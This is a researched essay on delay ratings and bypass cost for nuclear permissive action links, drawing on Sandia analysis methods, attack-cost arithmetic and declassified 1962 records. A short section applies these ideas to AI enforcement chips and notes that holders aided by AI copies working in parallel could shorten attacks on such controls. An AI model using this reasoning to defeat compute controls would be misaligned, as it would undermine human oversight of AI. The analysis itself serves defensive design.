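# Delay Time and Bypass Cost as Security Measures for Nuclear Use-Control Devices

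## What nuclear use-control devices are and what a delay rating measures

Nuclear use-control devices are locks and related mechanisms that let a nuclear weapon function when the proper authority orders its use and obstruct anyone else who tries to set it off. The best-known kind is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded device in or attached to the weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. The United States developed the first PALs in the early 1960s and later added other measures, some of which disable a weapon when somebody tampers with it. US officials describe the purpose of use control as preventing or delaying unauthorized use. Delay raises a problem of measurement, because a lock delays a particular person for a particular length of time.

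### American weapons on allied bases

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces across Western Europe. The allies supplied many of the aircraft and missiles, but American law required the United States to keep possession of the warheads. In November and December 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, inspected the bases. Their chairman, Chet Holifield, later described the findings at a closed committee hearing (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). He said that custody had, for practical purposes, passed to the host nations, leaving "just a token custody on our part". He pointed in particular to the aircraft on quick-reaction alert, which stood on the runway with American weapons aboard.

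Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* opens with Jerome Wiesner's account of one such runway. A foreign pilot sat in the cockpit of an armed aircraft, and the only sign of American control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. Asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, the sentry answered that he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist from Los Alamos who was advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb. (Anderson places the account, and President Kennedy's order for locks, after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, although Kennedy had signed the order that June.)

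Agnew suggested a better safeguard than gunfire, an electronic device whose master control would stay in American hands. It would protect against a seizure of the weapons or what Holifield called "a Colonel's Revolt". But General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to take command of NATO's forces, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that he did not want American troops to find their own weapons inoperative because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters or communications had failed.

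*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the revised 2020 edition of the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook*, calls this double demand the "always/never rule", meaning that the weapon must always work when it is supposed to and never detonate when it is not. The rule limits what a lock designer can do. A bank can make its vault slower to open for everybody, including staff, but a PAL has to open promptly for authorized users under wartime conditions and hold against everyone else.

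### Use control, safety and physical security

Electrically, a PAL is an open switch in the warhead's arming circuit that the right code closes. Closing the switch does not detonate the weapon, because the weapon still needs other signals, including a deliberate signal of human intent and, in many designs, sensor evidence that it is in flight towards a target.

Those further signals belong to nuclear safety, which deals with accidents. Like PALs, safety devices are open switches in the arming circuit, so outsiders easily confuse the two. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) distinguishes them by when they should close. (Stevens spent three decades at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers much of the non-nuclear hardware in US weapons.) A safety switch should close as late as practicable, after the weapon is irrevocably committed to its target,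 while a use-control switch should close as soon as practicable after authorization arrives, so that the force is ready. Because these timing requirements are opposite, Sandia kept the hardware separate and assigned it to separate design organizations.

The bigger difference between safety and use control is that use control must withstand people, who can study a device and return with better tools. The Department of Defense handbook describes a safety component, the stronglink, as an electrical combination lock that responds to only one pattern of pulses. Engineers check that this pattern does not resemble lightning, static or other natural signals. Because natural signals do not adapt to the design, engineers can assign a probability to the hazard. The probability of premature detonation must be no greater than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and no greater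 than one in a million per credible accident. Use control has no public equivalent to these figures, and Stevens explained why one would be hard to set. He wrote that the risk of deliberate misuse depends on the threat, and that analysts use scenarios because they cannot meaningfully define this risk as a probability.

Physical security, a third discipline, guards against theft and intrusion with fences, sensors, guards, and the rule that nobody is ever alone with a weapon. Its barriers delay intruders so that guards have more time to reach them. Use control applies when these measures have failed. Stevens defined it conceptually as the probability that an adversary could produce a nuclear detonation *given* the failure of physical security, so the adversary is assumed to have the weapon already.

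US officials use the word "surety" to cover all three disciplines. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) lists preventing accidents and preventing inadvertent or unauthorized use as separate objectives. The disciplines still overlap somewhat. The department's order on use control counts the theft of a nuclear explosive, as well as an unauthorized detonation, as "deliberate unauthorized use".

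### Picking, bypass, delay and denial

An attacker can get past a lock in two ways. *Picking* the lock means getting it to open as designed, by finding its code or key. *Bypass* means doing what the lock is meant to prevent without opening it. A burglar picks a safe by working out its combination and bypasses it by cutting a hole in the side.

The distinction matters because designers can often calculate resistance to guessing, the simplest form of picking, but can rarely calculate resistance to bypass. Suppose a bicycle padlock has a four-digit code and a thief can test one code every ten seconds. Trying all 10,000 codes takes just under 28 hours, and the thief will on average succeed after about 14. Adding two digits multiplies both times by a hundred but doesn't strengthen the shackle. Likewise, the length of a weapon's code is little guide to how long the weapon would resist someone who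 ignored the code. No formula exists for calculating that time, so designers have to estimate it by having skilled people attempt the bypass.

*Bypass cost* is everything an attacker's bypass attempt requires: time, expertise, design knowledge, equipment, money, and any sample devices ruined along the way. *Delay time* is the time component of that cost.

A designer can also aim for *denial*, a stronger goal than delay, which means preventing the forbidden use however long the attacker works. Claims of denial usually rely on mechanisms that disable the weapon in response to tampering. Denial still depends on the attacker, since the same mechanism would only delay someone with a workshop that could rebuild the disabled weapon. Stevens makes this explicit by defining command disablement, in which a person deliberately triggers the damage, as rendering parts of a weapon inoperable for a period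 of time "against a specific threat".

Official documents also use the word "deny" in other senses, which can confuse readers. In the Department of Defense handbook, denial means using guards and terrain to deprive intruders of surprise and concealment. The Energy Department uses "denial of authorized use" to mean sabotage that leaves the rightful owner with a weapon that does not work.

### The official wording from 1996 to 2026

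*Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a US Department of Defense manual, defines use control as the positive measures that allow authorized use and "prevent or delay unauthorized use of nuclear weapons". Its description of PALs mentions delay but not prevention. PALs require coded inputs and "delay deliberate unauthorized human acts from achieving a nuclear detonation". In the same passage, the department describes a stronger effect for two other warhead features, command disablement and active protection systems, which disable critical components.

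The Energy Department, which designs and builds the weapons, still uses the same terms thirty years later. Its *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons*, approved on 5 August 2026 to replace an order of May 2024, requires design attributes intended to "prevent or delay" deliberate unauthorized use. It defines use control as ensuring timely authorized use "while precluding or delaying unauthorized nuclear detonation", and protective measures partly by their ability to "increase the difficulty of or add to the delay in achieving" unauthorized use. The order does not define a PAL, though its reference list includes a manual on handling PAL codes.

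The *Use Control* entry in the Department of Energy's online glossary gives two versions of the definition. In one, use control "allows" timely authorized use, and in the other it "ensures" it. Both contain the words "precluding or delaying".

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* instead describes a PAL as a device to "preclude arming and/or launching until the insertion of a prescribed, discrete code", and use-control features as ones that "prevent unauthorized use". It mentions delay only under physical security, as one of five tasks alongside deterring, detecting, denying and defeating. The change in wording probably means little, because the handbook explains the system to a broad audience, whereas the Energy Department's order binds the people who design the weapons, and that order kept "delay". The handbook's description of a PAL also fits any lock in ordinary operation,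 including one that a determined person could bypass in an afternoon.

None of these documents specifies how long the delay must last. The 2026 order defines delay as an effect that "impedes" an adversary from reaching an asset or completing a malevolent act, so an obstruction lasting either a minute or a year would meet the definition.

### What a delay figure has to state

A thirty-minute delay rating for a lock is meaningless unless it is clear which attacker would need thirty minutes to defeat it.

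A delay rating depends first on who the attacker is. In the memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, ranked the possible aims of a lock by technical difficulty, from stopping a single psychotic individual to stopping a foreign power that had seized the weapon. A device that fully meets the easiest aim can still fail to meet the hardest. The rating also depends on the attacker's tools and knowledge. Someone who has the design drawings, or has practised on an identical device, may need minutes for a job that would take a stranger weeks.

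A delay rating depends on when timing starts and ends. If timing starts when intruders reach the perimeter fence, the rating includes the delay from the fence and the guards, whereas timing that starts with the weapon on the attacker's workbench measures only the lock. If the attackers spent six months preparing, a thirty-minute rating may cover only the final attempt. The end point also needs to be stated, because opening a casing, stealing the device and producing a nuclear yield are different achievements, and the last may take far longer than the first.

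When Sandia took on the development of more advanced use-control systems in 1963, Stevens recalled, it had no performance specification to design or test against, because nobody had defined the threats or the appropriate responses to them. So the laboratory set up a group to play the role of the attacker.

The average time in such tests can overstate the delay that guards can rely on. If five teams attack copies of a lock and succeed after 2, 6, 7, 9 and 11 hours, the average is 7 hours, but a guard force that plans on 7 hours arrives too late for two of the teams. The fastest time is safer to quote, but it is still only an upper limit on the delay the lock guarantees, since a sixth team might have needed one hour. A rating also becomes outdated as tools and skills improve. The Department of Energy accounts for this in its order by requiring periodic assessments of protective measures against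 "existing and emerging threats".

### Clock time, person-hours and net working time

The "hours" in a delay rating can mean several things. If four people take five hours to defeat a device, and all four are present throughout, the clock time is 5 hours and the labour is 20 person-hours. If nobody had a tool on the device for 1.5 of those hours, because the team was resting or studying what it had found, the net working time is 3.5 hours. Testers of safes commonly count net working time.

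Guards care about clock time, because it tells them whether they can arrive before the attackers finish. Person-hours matter more to someone estimating what the attack would cost to staff. Neither converts into the other without a further fact, namely how much of the work people can share out. If *s* hours of the job have to happen in sequence and *p* person-hours can be divided among *n* people, the clock time is *s* + *p*/*n*. Two quite different jobs fit the example of four people and five hours:

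| People | Clock time if all the work can be shared (*s* = 0, *p* = 20) | Clock time if four hours cannot be shared (*s* = 4, *p* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 hours | 8 hours |
| 4 | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 20 | 1 hour | 4 hours 12 minutes |

A bigger crew can finish the first job faster, which removes the protection. The second job takes at least four hours regardless of crew size, and most of the twenty people spend that time waiting. An owner given only the figure "20 person-hours" could not tell which of the two locks they had bought.

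### Enforcement hardware for AI

These old distinctions have become relevant again because of proposals for *enforcement hardware*, meaning chips or enclosures that let AI computation run only while set conditions are met. A chip might, for example, stop working unless it receives a fresh licence at regular intervals. As on the runway in 1960, one party sets the rule and another holds the device. But the holder of a chip may own the building, employ the guards and have thousands of identical chips to practise on, so an attack might be delayed for hours or even weeks without anyone coming to stop it. The attacker may also be a capable AI or have help from one. The AI could supply expertise the attacker lacks, and many copies working in parallel could shorten the part of an attack that can be divided among workers. The remaining protection would then be the part whose steps must be done in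 sequence.

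## When delay protects: detection, response and the cost of attack

Delay can protect something in two ways. It can hold attackers up until somebody arrives to stop them or, if nobody is coming, make the attack cost more than they would gain from it. An hour of delay may be ample when guards are ten minutes away but nearly worthless without guards, so the owner of a lock needs to know which kind of protection the delay is meant to provide.

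### Delay as time for guards to arrive

Much of the published theory comes from Sandia, whose engineers study how to protect nuclear sites as well as weapons. Mary Lynn Garcia, who worked there until 2010, set out the approach in a textbook, *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Garcia, 2007). Detection must be likely enough, and delay long enough, for guards to respond in time. Garcia gave one of the basic principles in an interview, *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013): "delay without detection is not effective". If the police need 20 minutes to reach a shop, the owner needs more than 20 minutes of delay. If the owner cannot build that much, they can empty the cash register at night instead.

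*Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson et al., 2013) describes an attack as a race between the attackers and the guards, who start only when somebody notices the attack. *Adversary task time* is the time the attackers need for each step, such as crossing open ground or getting through a door. Task time becomes delay only after detection, because undetected intruders can take as long as they like.

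The response must therefore take less time than the attackers still need when a sensor first detects them, a requirement that Aragon (2013), in *Physical Protection System Design*, calls *timely detection*. The *critical detection point* is the last place on the attackers' route where detection still leaves the guards enough time to arrive. An alarm does little good until someone has checked that it is real, so Sandia National Laboratories' *Critical Components of the Physical Protection System (PPS)* (2013) includes that check in the time the defenders need.

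### A worked example

In the 1970s Sandia developed a method called EASI, short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, which estimates the chance that guards reach the attackers in time. Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, illustrated it with a saboteur who sneaks into a nuclear facility. The guards take 4 minutes to respond on average. The attack has seven steps:

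| Step | Average minutes | Sensor that operates as the step begins | Minutes left to the attacker at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get through the fence | 2.0 | none | 10.6 |
| Cross the first half of the open ground | 1.0 | none | 8.6 |
| Cross the second half | 1.0 | camera, 30% chance of detection | 7.6 |
| Get through the outer door | 3.0 | none | 6.6 |
| Walk to the inner door | 0.5 | outer-door sensor, 97% | 3.6 |
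| Get through the inner door | 3.0 | none | 3.1 |
| Reach the equipment and finish | 0.1 | inner-door sensor, 97% | 0.1 |

The whole attack takes 10.6 minutes, more than twice the response time, and all three sensors miss the saboteur in fewer than one in a thousand attempts. But each door sensor triggers only after the saboteur is through the door, and the outer one leaves 3.6 minutes, which is less than the guards need. The camera is therefore the critical detection point, and it misses 70% of intruders. Bennett and Sasser also allowed a 10% chance that an alarm fails to reach the guards. If every step took exactly its average time, the chance of stopping the saboteur would be 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%.

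A well-informed attacker would plan around the critical detection point. Rivera and colleagues point out that the best plan may be to move stealthily until that point and then as fast as possible, because noise doesn't matter once the guards can no longer arrive in time. In this example, the saboteur could spend an hour creeping past the camera at no disadvantage, provided the camera did not pick up the movement.

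### Adding uncertainty

Real attackers and guards do not keep to average times. In EASI, the analyst gives each step, and the guards' response, a mean and a standard deviation, and treats the times as independent and normally distributed (the familiar bell curve). Suppose that when a given sensor operates, the attacker needs a further *a* minutes on average, with standard deviation σₐ, and the guards need *r* minutes, with standard deviation σᵣ. The guards' margin, meaning the attacker's remaining time minus the response time, is then also normally distributed. Its mean is *a* − *r* and its variance is σₐ² + σᵣ². The chance that the guards arrive first is the chance that this margin is above zero:

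chance of arriving first = Φ(*z*), where *z* = (*a* − *r*) / √(σₐ² + σᵣ²)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. It is 50% when *z* is 0, about 84% when *z* is 1 and about 98% when *z* is 2.

For the outer-door sensor, *a* is 3.6 and *r* is 4.0. The standard deviations are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.02 minutes for the three remaining steps and 0.16 minutes for the response. The variance of the margin is the sum of their squares, 0.126, so its standard deviation is 0.355 minutes. This makes *z* −0.4 / 0.355, or about −1.13, which gives the guards a 13% chance of arriving first. An alarm from the camera comes early enough that they are practically certain to arrive first, but one from the inner door comes too late for them to do so.

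The last step is to combine the sensors. The camera raises an alarm that reaches the guards with probability 0.27. In the other 73% of attacks, the outer-door sensor gets its chance, and its alarm reaches the guards with probability 0.97 × 0.9, or 0.873. The overall chance of interrupting the attack is therefore

0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 0.873 × 0.13 ≈ 0.35

This matches the 35% that Bennett and Sasser obtained on the calculator. They then changed the inputs one at a time. The first three rows of the table give their results, and the other rows apply the same formula to further changes.

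| Change to the site | Chance of interrupting the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| Camera detects 80% of intruders instead of 30% | 75% |
| Guards respond in 2 minutes instead of 4 | 91% |
| Inner door takes one minute longer | 87% |
| Fence takes ten minutes longer | 35% |
| Outer door takes ten minutes longer | 35% |
| Outer-door sensor operates when work on the door begins | 91% |

One more minute of delay at the inner door helps far more than ten at the fence, where extra delay adds nothing because the saboteur gets through before any sensor can operate. Ten more minutes at the outer door also add nothing, because the door's sensor operates only after the door has given way, and an alarm from the camera already left the guards enough time. Moving the door sensor raises the figure to 91% without adding any delay.

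All these figures give the chance that guards arrive in time, not the chance that they win the fight. Rivera and colleagues multiply the two to get the overall chance of success. If guards have an 87% chance of arriving in time, and those who do stop the attackers in 80% of cases, the overall chance is about 70%.

The same reasoning applies to a lock on a stolen nuclear weapon. The response is the search for the weapon, and only the delay that remains after the owners discover the theft is useful. Suppose a lock would delay the thieves for twelve hours from the moment they took the weapon. That lock gives the searchers twelve hours if the guards notice the theft immediately, but only four if nobody notices until the next shift arrives eight hours later.

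### Schwartau's inequality

Winn Schwartau brought this reasoning to computer security in the late 1990s, in *Time-based security explained* (Schwartau, 1998) and later writing. The rule is that a system is secure if

*P* > *D* + *R*

where *P* is the time for which the protection holds, *D* the time until somebody or something detects the attack, and *R* the time it takes to react and stop it. Subtracting *D* from both sides gives *P* − *D* > *R*, which is Sandia's condition again: the delay left after detection must exceed the response time. The subtraction also shows why a barrier in front of the first sensor is useless. Ten more minutes there add ten to *P* and ten to *D*, and the two cancel.

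Schwartau differs from the Sandia engineers over what to do when nobody knows *P*. In an article for *Cyber Defense Magazine*, Schwartau argues that nobody can measure how long a firewall or password system will hold, so a cautious owner should set *P* to zero. The intruder can then do as they please for an exposure time of *E* = *D* + *R*. A jeweller whose window breaks at one blow, whose alarm operates within a second and whose police take two minutes has an exposure time of 121 seconds. For a computer network, Schwartau supposes 10 seconds to detect an intruder, 2 minutes to notify someone, 5 minutes for that person to reach a keyboard and 2 minutes to fix the problem, a total of 9 minutes and 10 seconds. The owner must then ask how much an intruder could steal or damage in that time.

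Exposure time is a useful measure when losses build up gradually, as when thieves carry jewellery out of a shop. It is a poor measure for a nuclear lock, because the owner cares about a single event and cannot tolerate any exposure in which it could happen. Setting *P* to zero for such a lock would amount to having no lock, so the designer still has to estimate *P*, however roughly.

Published data on computer break-ins suggest that protection time is often much shorter than detection and response time combined. In *When to Invest in Security?*, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) searched a public database of 5,856 reported data breaches, of which 1,795 involved hacking or malicious software. Only 150 of those reports gave an exact time to discovery, which averaged 198 days. About a third of these victims found the intrusion within 60 days. Only five reports gave an exact figure for how long the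 thieves took to remove data, ranging from two days to two months. In the four cases with exact figures for both, the thieves removed the data before the victim discovered the intrusion, so even an instant response would have been too late. Four cases prove little about computer security in general, and Farhang and Grossklags judged the available timing data insufficient. Most organizations that use the inequality would have to guess at least one of its three terms.

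### When nobody responds, delay is a price

If the attackers have the device in their own building and nobody will come for it, delay alone won't stop them. They will finish if they keep working and have a method that works. Protection then depends on the whole bypass cost, because delay still takes wages, equipment and patience, and the attackers may decide that the prize isn't worth it.

The sum is easy to write down. Let *R* now stand for the one-off cost of research, meaning everything the attackers spend to find a method that works, including any devices they ruin along the way. Let *c* be the cost of applying the method to one device, *v* the value to them of each device they defeat, and *n* the number of devices. The attack pays when

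*n* × *v* > *R* + *n* × *c*

If *v* is no greater than *c*, the attack never pays, because every device loses money or at best breaks even before the research bill. If *v* is greater than *c*, rearranging gives the number of devices at which the attackers break even:

*n* = *R* / (*v* − *c*)

If an attack requires $1 million of research and a further $500 for each device, and each defeated device is worth $5,000 to the attacker, the break-even number is 1,000,000 / (5,000 − 500), or about 222. The attack therefore becomes profitable at the 223rd device.

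| Devices | Total cost | Average cost per device | Total value | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,500 | $1,000,500 | $5,000 | −$995,500 |
| 100 | $1,050,000 | $10,500 | $500,000 | −$550,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,500 | $5,000,000 | +$3,500,000 |
| 10,000 | $6,000,000 | $600 | $50,000,000 | +$44,000,000 |

This method is a *reusable bypass*, which is expensive to find but cheap to repeat on every device of the same design. A tester can correctly report that defeating one device in a laboratory cost a million dollars, but for an owner of 10,000 such devices, the protection is worth only about $600 per device.

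By the same formula, raising the cost per device deters an attacker who has thousands of devices more than raising the research cost does. Doubling the research cost only doubles the break-even number, to 445 devices, while raising the cost per device from $500 to more than $5,000 makes the attack a loss at any scale. A designer can also make the devices different enough that the attacker must repeat the research for each one. The total cost then becomes *n* × (*R* + *c*), and the attack pays only if a single device is worth more than *R* + *c*, regardless of the number of devices.

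Research can also fail. If the attackers estimate a one-in-four chance of finding a method, and would stop after a failure, they need four times as many devices to justify the research, or 889 in this example. This helps the defender until somebody finds a method and publishes it. Everyone who reads it can then start with *R* close to zero, so attacking even one device is profitable once *v* exceeds *c*.

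A terrorist group might value one working nuclear weapon so highly that *v* exceeds any plausible attack cost, *R* + *c*. Cost then stops only groups that cannot raise the money or find the people, so the designer has to consider whether an attacker could carry out the attack instead of whether it would be profitable. With mass-produced devices, such as AI chips, the number of identical copies can matter more than the value of each one.

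A response can still help after the first device has been bypassed, if the owner can detect the bypass and change the remaining devices. Suppose the method takes two hours per device and one crew works around the clock. An owner who replaces or repairs the remaining devices within 10 days of the first bypass loses 120 of them, too few for the attackers to recover their million dollars. An owner who takes 30 days loses 360, and the attack pays. Four crews working in parallel would reach 480 devices in the first 10 days, so the attack would pay even against the faster owner. The owner is in the same race as the guards, but is defending the devices that the attackers have not yet reached.

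### How long guessing a code takes

The bicycle padlock calculation also applies to longer codes and faster attackers. The table gives the time needed to try every code at two speeds, and the chance of guessing a random code if the lock allows only ten tries.

| Code length | Possible codes | All codes at one try a second | All codes at a million tries a second | Chance of success with ten tries |
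|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 10,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 0.01 seconds | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 digits | 1 million | 11.6 days | 1 second | 1 in 100,000 |
| 12 digits | 1 trillion | about 31,700 years | 11.6 days | 1 in 100 billion |

If the number of tries is unlimited, the protection from a code of a given length depends on how fast an attacker can try combinations. A twelve-digit code tried a million times a second gives the same protection as a six-digit code tried once a second. A designer who quotes a time in years is therefore assuming something about the attacker's equipment.

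A limit on tries makes the attacker's speed irrelevant. With a four-digit code and a ten-try limit, the attacker has one chance in a thousand whether the ten tries take a minute or a microsecond. Public accounts attribute this kind of limit to some later nuclear locks. The rightful user also has only ten tries, which is a drawback for a weapon that has to work on order. The limit works only if the attacker can't bypass the mechanism that counts the tries. Otherwise, the times in the middle columns apply again.

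An attacker's chance of success also rises with the number of devices. If 1,000 locks each have their own random four-digit code and allow ten tries, an attacker who uses every try has about a 63% chance of opening at least one, because the chance of failing on all of them is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. With six-digit codes, the chance of opening at least one falls to about 1%. If all 1,000 locks share one four-digit code, the limit does not stop this attacker, because ten different guesses on each lock cover all 10,000 possible codes.

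### Where the inputs come from

Every calculation above, except those for guessing, depends on estimates that often rest on very few tests. Rivera and colleagues report that budgets and schedules often limit barrier tests to six repetitions or fewer, and that many have only one to three. If six teams attack a door and all need more than 30 minutes to get through, the true share of teams that could do it faster might still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit below 5% would require 59 teams, all taking more than 30 minutes.

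The repetitions may not be comparable, because test crews learn and their later attempts tend to be quicker than their first. A real attacker usually gets one attempt and may have rehearsed on a copy. To allow for highly skilled attackers, some analysts halve the average time. This is a convention, and nobody has measured whether the best attackers are twice as fast as the average.

Analysts often try to compensate by assuming the worst at every step, but this can overcorrect. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps, and the analyst assumes a time for each that only one team in ten could match. If the ten times follow identical bell curves, only about one team in 40,000 would finish the whole attack that fast. The result can also depend on how the analyst divides the work. Rivera and colleagues give the example of blasting through a wall, which an analyst can enter as one task or as six,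 from setting the charge to clearing the debris. Six cautious estimates can add up to much less time than one cautious estimate for the same job.

The bell curve gives every task a small chance of taking negative time, which is usually harmless. The assumption that the steps are independent is a more serious weakness. A team that is quick at the first door is probably quick at the second, because the same skilled people are working on both. If sixteen steps each have a standard deviation of one minute, the total has a standard deviation of 4 minutes when the steps are independent, but 16 minutes when they are perfectly correlated. Very fast attacks then become much more common than the formula predicts.

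The cost calculation is no better founded, because the defender has to estimate what an unknown attacker would need to spend on research and what that attacker would gain from success. A defender who has never found a bypass can easily mistake that for evidence that finding one is expensive.

### Methods nobody has thought of

Better data would narrow these errors but would not reveal an attack that the analyst had left out. *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model* (Rodriguez, 2007), a Sandia training course, explains how analysts map the possible routes to a target. A typical site has hundreds, and the weakest route on the map determines the rating of the whole site. Adding a forgotten route can therefore lower the rating or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it. The same is true of attack methods, because a lock's delay time is the time taken by the fastest method the testers knew.

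*Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011), a National Research Council report requested by the US Congress, concluded that more exact calculation would do little to improve the protection of the nuclear weapons complex. This was mainly because there is no comprehensive analytical basis for listing the strategies that a "malicious, creative, and deliberate adversary" might use, or for assigning probabilities to them. The report advised against designing the complex's security with probabilistic risk assessment, which adds up the likelihood of every way a system can fail. It still recommended using some of the technique's tools to find weaknesses, along with deliberate efforts to imagine new kinds of attack.

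That is a reasonable way to treat EASI as well. The method is good at comparing changes to a site, and the finding that adding a minute at the inner door helps more than adding ten at the fence would hold despite sizeable errors in the inputs. The absolute probability is much less reliable. In the example, an extra minute at the inner door raised the chance of interruption to 87%. If the saboteur knows a way through that door that takes ten seconds instead of four minutes, the chance falls to 26%, even though the door, sensors and guards are unchanged.

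## Declassified records on the first nuclear locks

President Kennedy ordered locks for NATO's nuclear weapons in June 1962. His advisers had judged the available locks mainly by the kinds of people they would stop, and hardly anyone had written down how long the locks would hold. The only official figure in hours in the declassified papers is for the Jupiter missile's lock, which would have delayed someone able to take the warhead apart by two to four hours.

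### A safety switch becomes a lock

The first PAL grew out of work on preventing accidents. Around 1960 Sandia was equipping warheads with environmental sensing devices, switches that close only when they detect the conditions of a real delivery, such as a missile's acceleration. These are no use in a demolition charge, because soldiers put it in place by hand. Stevens recounted that Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented an electromechanical switch that could be used instead. The switch closed when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. Stevens called the series a code, "but not in a cryptographic sense". It only had to differ from any signal that could arise by accident, which is much easier than making a code that someone can't find by searching.

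Harold Agnew heard about Sandia's safety components at a routine briefing in 1960. After touring the NATO bases with the Joint Committee that winter, he realized that a coded switch could also keep control of a weapon in American hands. On 5 January 1961 the heads of Los Alamos and Sandia sent a proposal to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was responsible for building the weapons. It called for a coded receiver in a "relatively inaccessible location" inside the weapon, with a cable running to a connector that the crew could reach. The location provided much of the protection, because anyone bypassing the receiver would have to take the weapon apart, and reassemble it if they wanted it to work.

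Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013) describes the early version that Agnew showed to the Joint Committee. Two custodians each knew half of a four-digit code. Once they had entered it, authorized users had to wait between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes for the switch to open.

The armed services did not want the device. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, quoted by Schlosser, argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and they thought readiness mattered more. Three high-level committees studied the question during 1961. According to Stevens, some of their studies recommended no hardware, because committee members believed ordinary security was enough. The services also objected to the original name, "Prescribed Action Link", and had "Prescribed" changed to "Permissive".

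### Wiesner's four objectives

Kennedy then asked Jerome Wiesner for a technical review. In his memorandum of 29 May 1962, which the White House attached to Kennedy's order, Wiesner listed four purposes a lock might serve, in order of increasing technical difficulty. He considered how much the best available equipment would help with each, rather than designing a programme to meet any one of them.

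| Objective | Wiesner's judgement of the available equipment |
|---|---|
| Stop a disturbed individual | Existing precautions already did this at least in part, and the locks would add "probably decisive" protection |
| Meet the legal and political requirements of US control | Outside the scope of his review |
| Stop American or allied troops from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or in combat | The locks would "certainly deter" this |
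| Make the weapons unusable to an organized group or foreign power that seized them | Not fully achievable without further development |

He gave no times or probabilities for any of these, but his judgements make sense given what each kind of attacker would have to do. A disturbed individual has to act alone and before colleagues intervene, so even a modest lock might be enough to stop one. Troops have more time and more people, but a crew acting on impulse in a crisis would have to stop and dismantle a warhead, which gives them time to change their minds and officers time to notice. "Deter" seems the right word, since a determined and skilled crew could still have gone ahead if nobody interrupted them.

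A lock could meet the legal objective without resisting a thief for very long. American law required US possession of the warheads, and a lock whose code stayed with Americans would give that possession some substance. Wiesner had already concluded in February 1961 that the US military was operating illegally, according to the US Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*. Another participant mentioned a congressman who had found the American "key" to a supposedly two-key system hanging on a control-room wall.

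Seizure was the hardest case because attackers who carried a weapon away could work on it without a time limit. Agnew's proposal forced them to dismantle the weapon, but that delay would help only if somebody found them before they finished. Wiesner concluded that the objective required a mechanism to "assure the self-destruction" of the weapon if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

The United States already had a plan for weapons in danger of capture. Stevens describes a manual drafted in 1961 under which troops would destroy their weapons just before an enemy overran the site. That works against an advancing army if the defenders have enough warning to act. It is much less useful if the attackers surprise the guards or are allied troops on the base. A mechanism inside the weapon would not require a loyal soldier to be present. Sandia and Livermore, the other laboratory working on PALs, later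 pursued such designs, but none was available in 1962.

This left an awkward gap. The locks on offer were least effective against seizure, the threat that had led Agnew to suggest the device.

### The equipment and its price

Because no single lock suited every weapon, the AEC recommended several measures. Aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that required a preset numerical code. Bombs that could not easily take one would temporarily get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, a separate part the weapon needed to work. Crews would keep the plugs for these bombs in safes that could destroy their contents, along with the plugs for short-range missiles such as the Honest John and for the 8-inch artillery shell.

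The AEC had no specific hardware to offer for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry to fire. Its size made it hard to fit with a lock, and troops might have to use it close to the front.

Wiesner admitted that the equipment "leaves something to be desired". He supported a crash programme anyway, because development-quality hardware existed and installation could begin soon. He believed the locks were simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable, except that a weapon would not work if its crew never received the code.

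The AEC costed five programmes for the White House:

| Option | Weapons covered | Estimated completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
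| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces, including those for British systems | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | Option III plus weapons for US forces committed to NATO, except those on US delivery systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | Option IV plus US weapons based in Britain and those for carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Wiesner thought even the largest programme was cheap enough that the decision should rest on policy rather than cost. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose Option V in National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), which committed the government to buying "appropriate devices" for all nuclear weapons already dispersed or later to be dispersed to NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces. This nominally included the Davy Crockett, although no device existed for it. Kennedy also ordered urgent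 research into more advanced locks.

The difference between Options III and V is $13.2 million, so more than half the money would go to weapons assigned to American forces. That spending would address the threats the equipment handled best, a disturbed individual and unauthorized use by troops, but not the seizure by an ally of a weapon in allied service.

Kennedy may have had another reason for treating everyone alike. At the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's hearing in September 1962, Holifield told General Lemnitzer that representatives of the White House, the Pentagon and the State Department had stressed uniform treatment of the allies. Holifield disagreed and saw no need for locks on weapons aboard American ships. His committee had warned the president against fitting locks to every type of weapon before anyone had experience using them.

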